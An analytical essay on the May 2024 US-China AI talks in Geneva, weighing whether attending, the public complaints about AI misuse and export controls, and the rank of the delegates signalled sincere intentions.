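China had not joined the more than 50 governments that supported an American declaration on responsible military use of AI, and its readout of the talks reports no change. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that Chinese policy experts favoured human control over nuclear weapons, but that the country's leaders found the subject "politically unappealing". If he was right, those leaders would have given something up politically by making a pledge, even if it required no change in how China managed its weapons, and the pledge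 would have been a more interesting signal than another statement of principle. But its absence does not show that China wanted to give machines control of nuclear weapons, since leaders with no such plan might have found the subject just as unappealing.

China did not offer to limit its domestic use of AI. Keaten and Chan described its digital surveillance system, which uses AI alongside street cameras and the monitoring of chat apps, as one of the most intrusive in the world. The ministry's account did not mention surveillance. China had detailed rules on generative AI and laws against manipulative AI fakery, but it had adopted these before the talks for its own reasons, so explaining them to the Americans was not a concession.

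### Private assurances as cheap talk

The sceptic's theoretical argument comes from Patell and Guest, who call private diplomatic assurances a "canonical example" of cheap talk. They argue that such assurances are weak evidence, especially when the stakes are high, because a state with much to gain from deceiving its rival will say whatever the rival wants to hear.

The Geneva talks fit this description well. Because they were closed, voters and allies might never have learned if a government broke an assurance it gave there, and that government would have escaped the audience costs that make some public promises credible. Neither the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) nor the Chinese readout contains a promise about how the government issuing it would use AI towards the other.

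Both governments also had selfish reasons to attend. American technology experts told the Associated Press that the meeting could offer a glimpse of Beijing's thinking about AI, and Zhao named insight as one of China's motives. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that two years later, former officials similarly argued that renewed talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government planning to exploit its rival would value such information at least as much as a cooperative government would. It would therefore have been about as likely to attend, so Geneva resembles the easy meeting in the Bayes' rule example.

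However, if each side learned something useful, the other must have disclosed it, which weakens the sceptic's claim that neither gave anything up. Disclosure can harm a government's interests, though the harm in Geneva was probably small. The Americans had planned to describe company commitments and safety tests that they had already discussed in public, and China's regulations were public too. But only the delegates know whether anyone went beyond the prepared material.

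Patell and Guest argue that diplomacy still has some value. A rival can learn something from officials who emphasise the same goals over a long period, although the evidence is noisy. Regular contact also lets a government find out whether its rival believes its assurances, and it gives both a place to negotiate commitments that require larger sacrifices. These benefits depend largely on repetition, but the two governments held no official dialogue on AI in the two years after Geneva, as Xiao (2026) observed in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*. The stakes in May 2024 were lower than those Patell and Guest had in mind, so the incentive to lie was weaker and the delegates' words may have deserved somewhat more trust than the argument implies.

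### How far the case goes

Several observers at the time agreed with the sceptic that the talks had produced little. Geopolitechs introduced its translation of the Chinese readout with "Very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome." A month later, China-US Focus wrote that the meeting had produced no concrete decisions, deliverables or joint statement, and that this was expected. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), however, reports that Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-America Studies found the meeting constructive because it opened a channel on a subject that would need long-term cooperation. Gupta did not name a concession either, and the channel's value depended on whether the governments used it again.

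These judgments concern what the meeting achieved, not what each government gave up to attend. A government can give up a great deal to attend a meeting that achieves nothing. The American officials had also presented the talks as groundwork. In Kydd's model, even two trustworthy governments would avoid large concessions at first if they had little trust in each other, for fear of exploitation. The lack of concessions therefore makes Geneva weak evidence of good intentions, but does not make it evidence of bad ones.

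China may also have given up some leverage, which does not appear on the list, by attending the talks. It has repeatedly used dialogue as a bargaining tool. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended military talks with the United States and did not resume them until after the Woodside summit. It could have cancelled the Geneva talks over the US revocation of Huawei export licences a week earlier, but it sent its delegation anyway. This was a small sacrifice, and China would have made it even if it had wanted only information and a better image.

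Sceptics therefore have good grounds for saying that neither government made a material concession. Neither is known to have given up chips, weapons, secrets or legal rights in Geneva. But the meeting could still hurt a government politically at home, and Biden had agreed to these talks while Republicans in Congress were accusing his administration of being too soft on Chinese technology companies.

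## The view that attending carried a political price

On this view, attending the Geneva talks was a small but real signal, because both governments took political risks they could have avoided by staying away. Biden risked attacks from Republicans in an election year, and China risked looking weak by meeting the Americans without getting anything in return.

### Critics in Washington

Biden's critics were loudest in November 2023, when he agreed to the AI talks. On the eve of the Woodside summit, Senator Jim Risch, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and 21 Republican colleagues, including Marco Rubio, Ted Cruz and Lindsey Graham, warned against concessions to Xi. Their statement, *Risch, Colleagues* (2023), issued by Risch's office, does not mention AI. After the summit, Risch accused Biden of "caving to Xi in exchange for a series of meaningless working groups"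 in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Risch on Biden-Xi Meeting*. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in the committee's *McCaul on President Biden's Disappointing Meeting with Chairman Xi* (2023) that senior meetings which brought nothing in return made the United States "look incredibly weak".

Some of the criticism concerned the planned AI talks themselves. The day after the summit, The Washington Times (2023) reported that critics were warning Biden not to trust China to keep any agreement on AI. It quoted Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, who wanted Biden to threaten a strong response if China used AI to interfere in the 2024 election.

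The attack closest in time to Geneva came from Mike Gallagher, who had recently chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security advisor. In their April 2024 essay *No Substitute for Victory*, they wrote that Biden's policy of "managing competition" risked diplomacy that aimed for cooperation but generated "only complacency". According to a hostile summary in Responsible Statecraft's *House China hawk lights a match on his way out the door*, they called for Washington to suspend dialogue with Beijing. On 8 May, six days before the talks, they defended the essay in The Washington Post's *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024) and compared Biden's approach to the failed détente with the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

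All of this was public, so Beijing could at least see the American risk. That risk came from Democrats as well as Republicans. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) wrote of the Woodside summit that Biden "cannot afford to appear conciliatory", because both parties were hostile to China. His officials defended the Geneva talks before they began. One told reporters that "intense competition requires intense diplomacy", as NY1 reported, and another told Radio Free Asia that the talks continued a Cold War tradition of discussing safety with rivals.

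But no prominent member of Congress seems to have objected publicly to the Geneva meeting itself. Much of the anger in November 2023 was about concessions. McCaul complained that the administration had removed a Chinese organisation from the Entity List. This was a police forensic institute, which the United States removed in exchange for Chinese help against fentanyl, according to a Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China policy that draws on interviews with former officials (2026). Fox News covered a rumoured agreement to limit AI in nuclear weapons and drones, which the two presidents never signed. The Geneva delegates made no trade and signed nothing, so critics had little to attack.

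### Allies, standing and secrets

American allies might have worried that Washington would make agreements with Beijing without consulting them. Risch argued that earlier efforts to appease China had led the administration to slow aid to Taiwan and sacrifice its allies' interests. The administration consulted allies before Geneva, which suggests that it wanted to prevent such complaints, but officials did not say that any ally had objected.

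There is better evidence that allies wanted the two countries to talk. According to the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 history, allied governments privately warned Washington after Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan that they feared a collision with China. The warnings helped persuade Biden to seek a regular channel between his national security advisor and a senior Chinese official. So the AI talks may have pleased as many allies as they worried.

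The meeting also gave Beijing some standing by presenting China as one of the two governments that mattered most in AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry listed its official as an equal co-chair with the two Americans. China seems to value such recognition. When the two countries agreed to new AI talks in 2026, Beijing announced them as a formal outcome of a summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

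Such recognition may do the United States little harm. Some critics complained that when Biden's cabinet members visited Beijing in 2023, they looked like suitors seeking an audience with Xi. Holding the AI talks on neutral ground in Geneva avoided that problem. According to the Carnegie history, Biden's courtesies to Xi at Woodside, which included showing him a photograph of the young Xi in San Francisco, served a purpose "at little cost to the United States". American officials hoped that the AI talks would raise their own country's standing too.

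The last risk for the Americans was disclosing too much. An official who explains which AI dangers worry Washington most may also reveal what American models can nearly do, or which hazards American testers cannot yet detect. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, advises the US government to work closely with AI developers before talking to China, so that its officials do not accidentally reveal intellectual property or security information. He would also exclude some subjects, such as the methods each side uses to make models disclose sensitive data, and specialist biological knowledge. He was writing about the talks planned for 2026, but his warning also applies to 2024 because, by his account, the Americans came to Geneva for a detailed discussion of extreme risks.

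This risk, unlike the others, might have been greater for an untrustworthy United States. A government that planned to use AI against China would lose more by explaining its understanding of the technology than one that mainly wanted to prevent accidents. But a government with such plans could still have attended and said less. Only the Chinese delegates could judge how frank the Americans were, and a frank presentation would have reassured them more than the Americans' presence did.

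### What China risked

China sent its delegation after the United States had publicly ruled out any relief from export controls. According to Singer, the United States also rejected easing them in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety.

It can be awkward for a Chinese official to return from talks with nothing. In the fentanyl negotiations, the Americans thought their counterparts needed to show their superiors that China "had received something in return". The Carnegie Endowment's history also reports a theory that Chinese military officers avoided talks with the Pentagon because, if they raised China's objections and the United States carried on regardless, they could appear not to have delivered the message strongly enough. Yang Tao and his colleagues ran a similar risk in Geneva, a week after Washington revoked the Huawei licences. However, the theory comes from American accounts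 of the Chinese military, and diplomats may have less to fear because talking to foreigners is their job.

China also had a general argument against risk-reduction talks. In military diplomacy, it officially maintained that better crisis communication would embolden the United States to act more aggressively, and that the Americans could best reduce the danger by withdrawing their forces from the region. A government that believed this would have seen a meeting about managing AI risks as a favour to Washington. However, China had not publicly applied this argument to AI, and its president had agreed to the talks.

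The two-country format was also awkward for China, which wants the United Nations to lead on AI rules. China-US Focus explains that this is partly to stop the American government and American companies from dominating the rules, and partly to appeal to developing countries that have no leading AI firms. The United States has put more effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. By meeting the Americans alone, China risked suggesting to those developing countries that the two strongest powers would decide the rules between themselves.

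China managed this risk fairly easily. Its delegates used the meeting to argue for a leading role for the UN, and their government said so the next day. China also held bilateral talks on AI with France and Russia that month, so it evidently saw no contradiction between such talks and the UN's role.

The Chinese state press presented the lack of American concessions as reflecting well on China. Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, told Global Times that China had shown great responsibility in dealing with the United States on AI. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that American hardliners would not change their attitude, but that China still hoped to cooperate out of concern for global interests. If Chinese readers accepted this account, attending under pressure improved their government's image at home. The press could also say that the delegates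 had protested in person against American restrictions, which made them look less like supplicants.

### China's record of suspending talks

The best argument that China sacrificed something by attending is that it often withholds dialogue. American officials told Carnegie Endowment researchers that Beijing saw opportunities to communicate as "essentially gifts" or "rewards for good behavior", whereas Washington considered keeping channels open a basic duty of responsible governments. China cut or suspended contacts at least three times in the two years around the Geneva talks.

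| Date | What provoked China | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on matters such as returning illegal immigrants |
| February 2023 | The American shooting down of a Chinese balloon | Suspended bilateral channels and froze out the US ambassador in Beijing |
| July 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | Put off a new round of talks on nuclear arms control |

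*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records the first case. China cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy and talks on safety at sea. The Carnegie history describes the second case.

The third came two months after Geneva. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said that China would "hold off discussion" on a new round of arms control talks, according to Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*. The two governments had met only once in this series, on 6 November 2023. Lin said the arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks, as DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reported. Chinese leaders may have had other reasons too, as Kulacki (2024) suggests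 in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, citing the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks.

These cases show that China does not always attend meetings it has agreed to, so its attendance in Geneva was not certain, but they do not show that it was tempted to cancel in May 2024. Two of the three disputes were about Taiwan, the third was about a balloon the United States had shot down, and none was about technology controls. China agreed to the AI talks at Woodside after the United States had restricted exports of AI chips, and the Carnegie history calls its response to new technology and investment restrictions in 2023 and 2024 "comparatively subdued". The Huawei decision and the tariffs were therefore not the kind of provocation that usually led Beijing to withdraw from talks.

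China could also still withhold talks after going to Geneva, as it showed by doing so again in July. Attending meant, at most, passing up one chance to withhold them.

### Whether audiences punish broken assurances

Attending could also expose a government to audience costs later. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) as evidence that such costs can make assurances credible. Takei surveyed 1,515 American adults in May 2024. Each read about a future in which either China or Japan announces a massive military build-up. Half also read that the build-up departed from that country's earlier commitment (China's promise of a "peaceful rise" or Japan's policy of military restraint). All then rated from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in future.

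News of the broken commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points, and the share of people who thought they would be likely to believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average rating fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91, and that share fell by 5 percentage points, a drop that was not statistically significant. Takei had expected this difference, on the theory that people judge a rival's misconduct more harshly than an ally's.

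The design separates the effect of breaking a promise from that of aggressive behaviour, because every respondent read about a build-up and only the information about the promise varied. But the results were weaker when Takei asked whether people supported the change of policy, wanted their government to work with the country, or trusted its government or its citizens. Only three of these eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and none of the measures showed a larger loss for China than for Japan. A government that breaks a promise may therefore become less believable without losing the cooperation it wants.

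Takei's respondents were foreigners judging China and Japan, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether voters punish their own leaders. Another survey experiment, *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy and colleagues, 2015), found that Americans disapproved more of a president who broke a promise to stay out of a conflict. Takei and a co-author failed to reproduce that result in 2023. Even a real domestic cost does not help if the other side fails to notice it, a point *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) makes about threats.

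The bigger difficulty in applying this research to Geneva is that the readouts contained almost no promises for an audience to enforce. But the two presidents had publicly agreed at Woodside to hold the talks. If broken commitments damage a country's credibility, as the experiments suggest, either government would have lost credibility by staying away in May 2024, so both had a selfish reason to attend.

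### Would an insincere government have paid as much?

Republican senators would have attacked a president who wanted to exploit China through the talks as readily as one who wanted to make AI safer, because they objected to the meeting itself and could not see his motives. The insincere president might even have drawn less criticism, by privately telling sympathetic senators his real aim. The opposite argument is that a more hostile administration would probably depend more on voters who dislike China, and might lose more of their support over a friendly photograph with Chinese officials. There is no good evidence for choosing between these arguments.

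Later events suggest that almost any president who meets Xi will be criticized for it, whatever his outlook, so accepting that criticism is weak evidence of his intentions. After Donald Trump's summit in Beijing in May 2026, ten Democratic senators agreed in a statement by the Senate Foreign Relations Democrats that dialogue was important, but accused him of failing to advance American objectives. When his administration then planned its own AI talks, Semafor found that senators did not divide neatly by party. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, thought the talks would probably lead to the theft of intellectual property, while James Lankford, a Republican, supported them.

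The Biden administration had also limited the political damage in advance by promising so little. Nobody could accuse it of bargaining away the chip controls when it had ruled out bargaining, though critics could still call the talks pointless. In November 2023 Risch had mocked nuclear meetings with "absolutely nothing to show for them" and demanded concrete results and senior Chinese participants, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Risch on U.S.-China Arms Control Meeting*. Geneva would have failed to meet at least the first of these demands. But being accused of wasting time is less damaging than being accused of appeasement, and by May 2024 the administration had already endured the worst of the criticism over Woodside. Attending the talks therefore added little to the political damage it had already suffered at home by agreeing to them.

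The political downsides for China are harder to assess because they arose inside a secretive system. If Yang's superiors thought less of him for returning without concessions, Washington could not reliably know. It could at least see that China had passed up a chance to use withholding dialogue as leverage. That might also have been a greater sacrifice for an untrustworthy China, since a government that intends to coerce its rivals has more use for leverage. But a China that only feared American pressure would have valued the same leverage for its own protection.

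Refusing to attend would probably have damaged trust more than attending improved it. But Beijing so often suspends talks over Taiwan or other grievances that American officials could have read a cancellation in May 2024 as one more protest, this time against the tariffs or the Huawei decision, and learned less from it about what China intended to do with AI. An American cancellation would have been more surprising, because Washington had spent years telling Beijing that rivals should keep talking despite their disputes.

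## What the complaints about misuse and export controls signalled

Both governments attended the talks in Geneva. The next day, Washington publicly complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing publicly protested against American restrictions. Attending was at best a weak sign of good intentions, so a public accusation might have outweighed it. Whether it did depends on what each complaint referred to and whether a government with good intentions would have kept quiet.

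### What "misuse" could mean

Outsiders have to infer what the White House meant by "misuse" from what officials said before the meeting. According to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024), officials planned to "reiterate concerns" about Beijing's use of AI and its potential effect on American security, and one mentioned civilian, military and national security uses.

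Military use fits that description best. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that the Geneva meeting focused on military applications, although neither readout mentions them. But Washington could hardly call all military use of AI misuse, because, as Keaten noted, it was trying to stay ahead of Beijing in AI weapons. The Americans may have objected to particular military uses, or to China having such capabilities at all. The second objection would have alarmed Beijing more, since China could have satisfied it only by giving up military AI.

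"National security" uses probably included spying and hacking. Tarun Chhabra, one of the two American leaders in Geneva, gave cyber operations as an example of the danger when ChinaTalk interviewed him in September 2025 (*Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*). By then he was head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic. He said Chinese cloud companies provide computing and cybersecurity services to the country's security agencies and would obviously offer them AI too. He did not discuss Geneva, so the interview shows only how he saw the problem 16 months later.

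The evidence for election interference is weaker. Keaten and Chan reported that some American lawmakers feared China would support AI-generated political disinformation, but an official had said before the talks that the subject was not specifically on the agenda. China's surveillance of its own citizens is another possibility, though it has less to do with the security of the United States and its allies.

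"Misuse" therefore most likely meant military and intelligence use, but this is an inference. Because the public complaint did not specify the conduct Washington objected to, it could not show that Washington would relax if the conduct stopped. The delegates may have been more specific in private.

### The restrictions China protested against

The Chinese Foreign Ministry did not name particular rules in its protest, but Harjani, in a commentary for RSIS, took it as a clear reference to the Commerce Department's export controls. By May 2024, three measures had restricted China's AI industry the most.

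| Date | Measure | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce Department chip rules | Sales to China of the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputing, and of equipment for making advanced chips |
| August 2023 | Biden's executive order on investment | American investment in Chinese work on advanced semiconductors, quantum technology and some AI systems |
| October 2023 | Revised chip rules | Slightly weaker chips that companies had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and sales through other countries |

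The South China Morning Post (2024) reported that the 2022 rules stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The limit depended on both a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections for the Chinese market. The 2023 revision covered those versions too, because it dropped the test of connection speed and measured only computing power, both in total and relative to the chip's size. It also required licences for sales to many more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

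The investment order called for banning some investments and requiring investors to report others. It had no direct legal effect on investors in May 2024 because the Treasury was still writing the detailed rules. Harjani also mentioned proposals to limit Chinese access to cloud computing for training AI models, which would have closed one way around the chip rules.

American officials justified these measures as protection against military use. Chhabra argued that Chinese technology companies had stopped resisting demands from the security services after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view. He said it was therefore safe to assume that the army and intelligence agencies would get any civilian technology they found useful. If so, a rule that covered only military buyers would not prevent military use.

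But a rule that also covers civilian buyers holds back a whole industry. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, guessed that at most about 2 per cent of the chips would go directly to uses such as modelling nuclear weapons. Chhabra accepted that there would be "some collateral impact". Schneider also quoted Jake Sullivan as saying that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Chhabra defended this aim by comparison with the Cold War. He said the idea of staying just two generations ahead became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no major rival, and no longer suited a contest with China.

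Beijing sees the controls as containment. Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University told Global Times that the United States wanted to maintain its advantage in AI and suppress China's development. Sullivan himself said something close to the first part, that the United States wanted to keep its advantage. Washington may have wanted the lead purely for protection, but a Chinese company that cannot buy the chips is just as badly off whatever the motive.

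The American complaint about misuse and the Chinese complaint about export controls were largely about the same policy. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) observed that American worries about misuse partly justified the export restrictions, and a Project Syndicate commentary described the chip controls as a way to limit China's military AI. Chinese officials who heard the complaint about misuse could reasonably conclude that the controls would stay.

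### Playing conflict down and playing it up

Whether a complaint is bad news depends on what the two governments are trying to do. A state engaged in what Yoder calls reassurance has a reason to hide disagreements, so when it complains openly, it reveals a disagreement it would rather its rival not see.

In coercive bargaining, both states know that they want different things, but neither knows how far the other will go to get what it wants. Each has a reason to exaggerate, either by asking for more than it wants or by pretending to care more than it does. China might demand that the US remove every chip restriction when it would settle for a few, or hint that it would abandon AI talks over the controls when it would not. A complaint is normal in such a dispute and is weak evidence of the state's wider intentions.

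Yoder argues that US–China relations have shifted towards bargaining. As China's rise slowed and the two countries came to see their goals as incompatible, Beijing stopped playing down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea and began to stress its willingness to fight for them. But he adds that two states can bargain over one issue while reassuring each other on another. A threat also works better with an assurance, because the target has no reason to give in if it expects to be punished anyway.

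In its readout, China's Foreign Ministry played down conflict over AI risks and international rules by describing views that both sides shared and offering more communication, but it also complained about the US restrictions. China had reason to do both, since the chip controls are a precaution it would like to talk Washington out of and also something it would like to bargain over. Singer supports the bargaining explanation when he writes that the Chinese officials came to Geneva motivated to lift the controls.

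The protest was weak as coercion, though, because the ministry announced no deadline and did not make further talks conditional on easing the controls. China also had a reason not to exaggerate the harm, since Washington would have taken that as evidence that the controls were working.

Washington signalled resolve by refusing in advance to bargain over its technology policies. Its complaint about misuse could still have reassured Beijing if American officials used it to explain that they restricted chips because of specific Chinese conduct and not to keep China weak. Yoder notes that states seeking to reassure a rival tend to attribute their unfriendly acts to concerns that are less threatening to the rival. But a United States determined to hold China back would have given the same explanation, and the White House did not connect the misuse with the controls in its readout.

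Chhabra's account of the administration's diplomacy gives Beijing another reason for suspicion. He told ChinaTalk that the strategy was to take the steps needed for American technological leadership while keeping a diplomatic channel open and explaining the reasons clearly, to limit the "blowback". He was speaking about China policy in general, but if the AI talks were part of that strategy, Washington attended partly to make its restrictions easier to maintain, and Chinese officials could have seen its friendliness as a way to protect them.

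### Hostility, home audiences or candour

Under the rule for revising beliefs, a complaint should lower trust only if an untrustworthy government was more likely to make it than a trustworthy one. In the invented example of the easy meeting, attendance raised trust from 0.30 to 0.31. If a trustworthy rival that attended would complain 90 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one 95 per cent, the complaint lowers trust back to 0.30. If both are equally likely to complain, trust stays at 0.31. Such a small difference can cancel the reassurance only because attendance raised trust so little.

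Even a well-meaning China would probably have complained about controls that damaged its companies, and a well-meaning United States would probably have objected to military uses of AI that it thought dangerous. The complaints would be better evidence of hostility if either government had made a new demand, threatened the other or refused to discuss AI risks until it got its way. Neither is known to have done so. Xi had raised the restrictions with Biden six months earlier, and both governments had left time in Geneva for grievances. The harshest language came from Global Times, which cited experts on the "malicious intent" of the United States in making AI part of its strategic competition.

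Some American experts take a darker view of China's motives. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, argued in 2026 that China saw the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions and close the gap in AI, according to Domino Theory. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* summarizes him as predicting that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". If the same was true in 2024, the protest was an opening bid. That still would not prove hostility, because China would have wanted the chips even if its aims were purely peaceful.

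Each government may also have complained mainly for its own public, to make attending the talks easier to justify. Each reported the complaint it had made and left out the one it had received, as one would expect of governments wanting to look firm at home. American officials had also told reporters in advance that they would raise concerns about China, which gave them an answer to Biden's critics and would have made silence embarrassing. However, governments routinely leave criticism of themselves out of such summaries, and Watson's single sentence on misuse gave American hawks little. Notes of the meeting would be better evidence, particularly if they showed that the delegates were milder in private.

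If the complaints were meant for domestic audiences, they also made attendance a weaker signal of sincerity. By adding a complaint to its readout, a government can avoid some of the criticism it would face at home for attending, whether or not it is sincere.

The most hopeful reading is that candour about the disputes made the rest of the exchange more believable. This has some theoretical support. Yoder describes a model by the political scientist Robert Trager in which two states bargain over two issues. A state that admits it cares less about one issue gives up its chance of winning on it, which makes its claim about the other credible. By analogy, a government that openly disagrees about chips might be more convincing when it says it worries about AI accidents.

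Neither government is known to have given anything up by complaining in Geneva, and each already knew what the other resented. Candour would be a better explanation if one side had admitted something unflattering about its own conduct, or if the other had acted on what it heard. A columnist for Townhall (2026) wrote that many officials understood that an AI threat from either country's companies endangered both, even as they complained about export controls. This suggests that a person can resent the controls and worry sincerely about AI, but not that the resentment makes the worry more credible. Singer's judgment that the two sides had expected different conversations also counts against explaining the complaints as candour.

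The public record best fits the second reading for the American complaints, and a mixture of domestic politics and bargaining for the Chinese ones. Either way, the complaints probably did little to change what the governments thought of each other. Chinese officials had better evidence of American intentions in the export controls themselves, which would have been just as restrictive if nobody had mentioned them in Geneva.

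### Whether to keep export controls out of risk talks

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments should discuss export controls outside their AI talks. They wrote in July 2026, after President Donald Trump and Xi had agreed to new AI talks, and complained that the Geneva discussions had "veered into political and trade concerns". They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare methods for dealing with a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure.

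Under their plan, each side would adopt safety measures because it wanted them for itself, not in exchange for action by the other. Their example is the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made later in 2024. By their account, neither government's policy depended on the other's, so the two negotiated only when and how to make the statement. They also argue that Washington should not use safety talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models, for instance by pressing China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

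McGuire also wants to keep export controls out of the talks, but while tightening them. He told Politico that a larger lead would let the United States develop the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. China would then be discussing safety with a government that was openly trying to increase its advantage.

The obvious objection to separating risk talks from export controls is that China has no reason to accept it. If Washington wants the talks more than Beijing does, China can bargain with its participation, and it gives up that leverage by attending without asking for relief from the controls. The separation is also artificial if Washington restricts chips because it fears what China will do with AI, since the controls are then an American policy on AI risk. Harjani thought it impossible to isolate AI talks completely from the wider relationship.

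Several Americans who disagree about the controls still link them to safety. Anthropic argued in a policy memo that tighter controls would help safety, because a close race would push companies to release products before testing them properly. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that publicly portraying Chinese progress as dependent on illicit methods would make technical talks harder. Domino Theory reported that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations called the controls "an act of aggression" and suggested that Washington consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. Singer rejects trading chips for safety commitments.

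China has, however, repeatedly entered talks without getting relief. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Beijing had wanted to reopen the subject of controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment more consistently than any other, but the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September 2026 that these controls were excluded from talks in New York. China may have valued the talks for their own sake, or it may have hoped to raise the controls later. It has kept the second option open. Its Commerce Ministry described the AI dialogue as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026), which keeps AI close to the trade disputes from which MacCarthy and Schonander would separate it.

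The objection was probably stronger in 2024 than in 2026. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) says chip controls were absent from the May 2026 summit partly because China's progress towards making its own technology had reduced the urgency of relief from the controls. Singer adds that China has invested more in AI safety since Geneva, so it has more reason to discuss extreme risks even if it gets no chips in return. Some resentment remains, though. In Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), George Chen of the Asia Group, an American consultancy, said that China regarded Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in the two countries' AI competition.

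Separation may make talks easier to hold, but it limits how much they can reassure China, because of the uncertainty about motives that Yoder describes. A United States that wanted to keep China permanently behind in AI could still sincerely want to prevent accidents. Beijing could therefore infer little from US willingness to discuss accidents about why Washington was withholding the chips.

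## Who was sent and how well they were prepared

The choice of delegates may be better evidence of commitment than the complaints are. A government that takes a meeting seriously usually sends officials with some authority and knowledge of the subject, and agrees on an agenda with the other side beforehand. Critics have faulted one or both governments in Geneva for lacking expertise and preparing poorly, and observers have disagreed even about how senior the delegates were.

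### The rank of the delegation heads

None of the three co-chairs was near the top of his own hierarchy.

| Official | Post in May 2024 | Who stood above him |
|---|---|---|
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council senior director for technology and national security, ranked as a special assistant to the president | Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, and his deputies |
| Seth Center | Acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, State Department | Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, his deputies and the under secretaries |
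| Yang Tao | Director-general for North American and Oceanian affairs, Foreign Ministry | Wang Yi, the foreign minister, and his vice and assistant ministers |

Chhabra was a special assistant to the president, the lowest of the three ranks the White House gives its senior staff. Sullivan held the highest. Center was filling his post temporarily. *China-US artificial intelligence talks ‘deep, professional and constructive’*, by Zhuang, Han and Sim, names Yang as the sole leader of the Chinese team. He ran one of the ministry's regional departments. Sullivan, Wang and Blinken had all helped to arrange the talks, then left them to subordinates.

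Reporters nevertheless described the delegates as very senior. The Associated Press wrote of "high-level White House and State Department officials", and The Japan Times of "top" officials. In his commentary for RSIS, Harjani called the same people "mid-level officials". They agreed on the facts but judged seniority by different standards. Most people would consider someone who works for the president and leads a national delegation important, whereas Harjani was presumably counting the ranks between the delegates and their leaders. The press label also covers a wide range of ranks, since Magnier had used "high-level" for the January meeting between Sullivan and Wang. Geopolitechs counted the heads of the American delegation among the highest-level officials in technology and national security, which is fair if one compares them only with others working on that subject.

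### What seniority can signal

Sending a senior official can show commitment in several ways. A foreign minister who spends seven hours on AI gives up seven hours he could have spent on Taiwan or trade. A senior official can also make promises on his government's behalf without asking permission. And if the meeting goes badly, the failure embarrasses him and makes headlines.

Committing a minister's time, giving a delegate authority and risking embarrassment do not all help to tell a trustworthy government from an untrustworthy one. Either kind of government might commit a minister's time to look responsible to the rest of the world. A delegate's authority is more revealing, because a government that wants to avoid commitments has reason to send someone who must refer every question back to his capital. But the Americans had planned only an exchange of views in Geneva, so a more powerful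 delegate would have had little to agree to. The risk of embarrassment is informative only if an untrustworthy government expects the meeting to fail and cares who gets the blame.

Rank is also hard to interpret because governments usually send officials of similar rank to meet each other. A minister would not normally travel to meet a director-general. The two sides probably agreed on the level of the talks, in which case it is weak evidence of which side cared more.

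Officials of this rank may also have suited the task. Few ministers have seven hours to compare safety tests and regulations, or know enough to do it well. The people who write a government's policy papers can explain them better and follow up with their counterparts afterwards. When a rumour spread in 2026 that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, to the next talks, the Brookings commentators MacCarthy and Schonander warned that he would give a technical exchange "a political tinge". They accepted that he might also bring authority, and wanted Washington to send both senior officials and experts.

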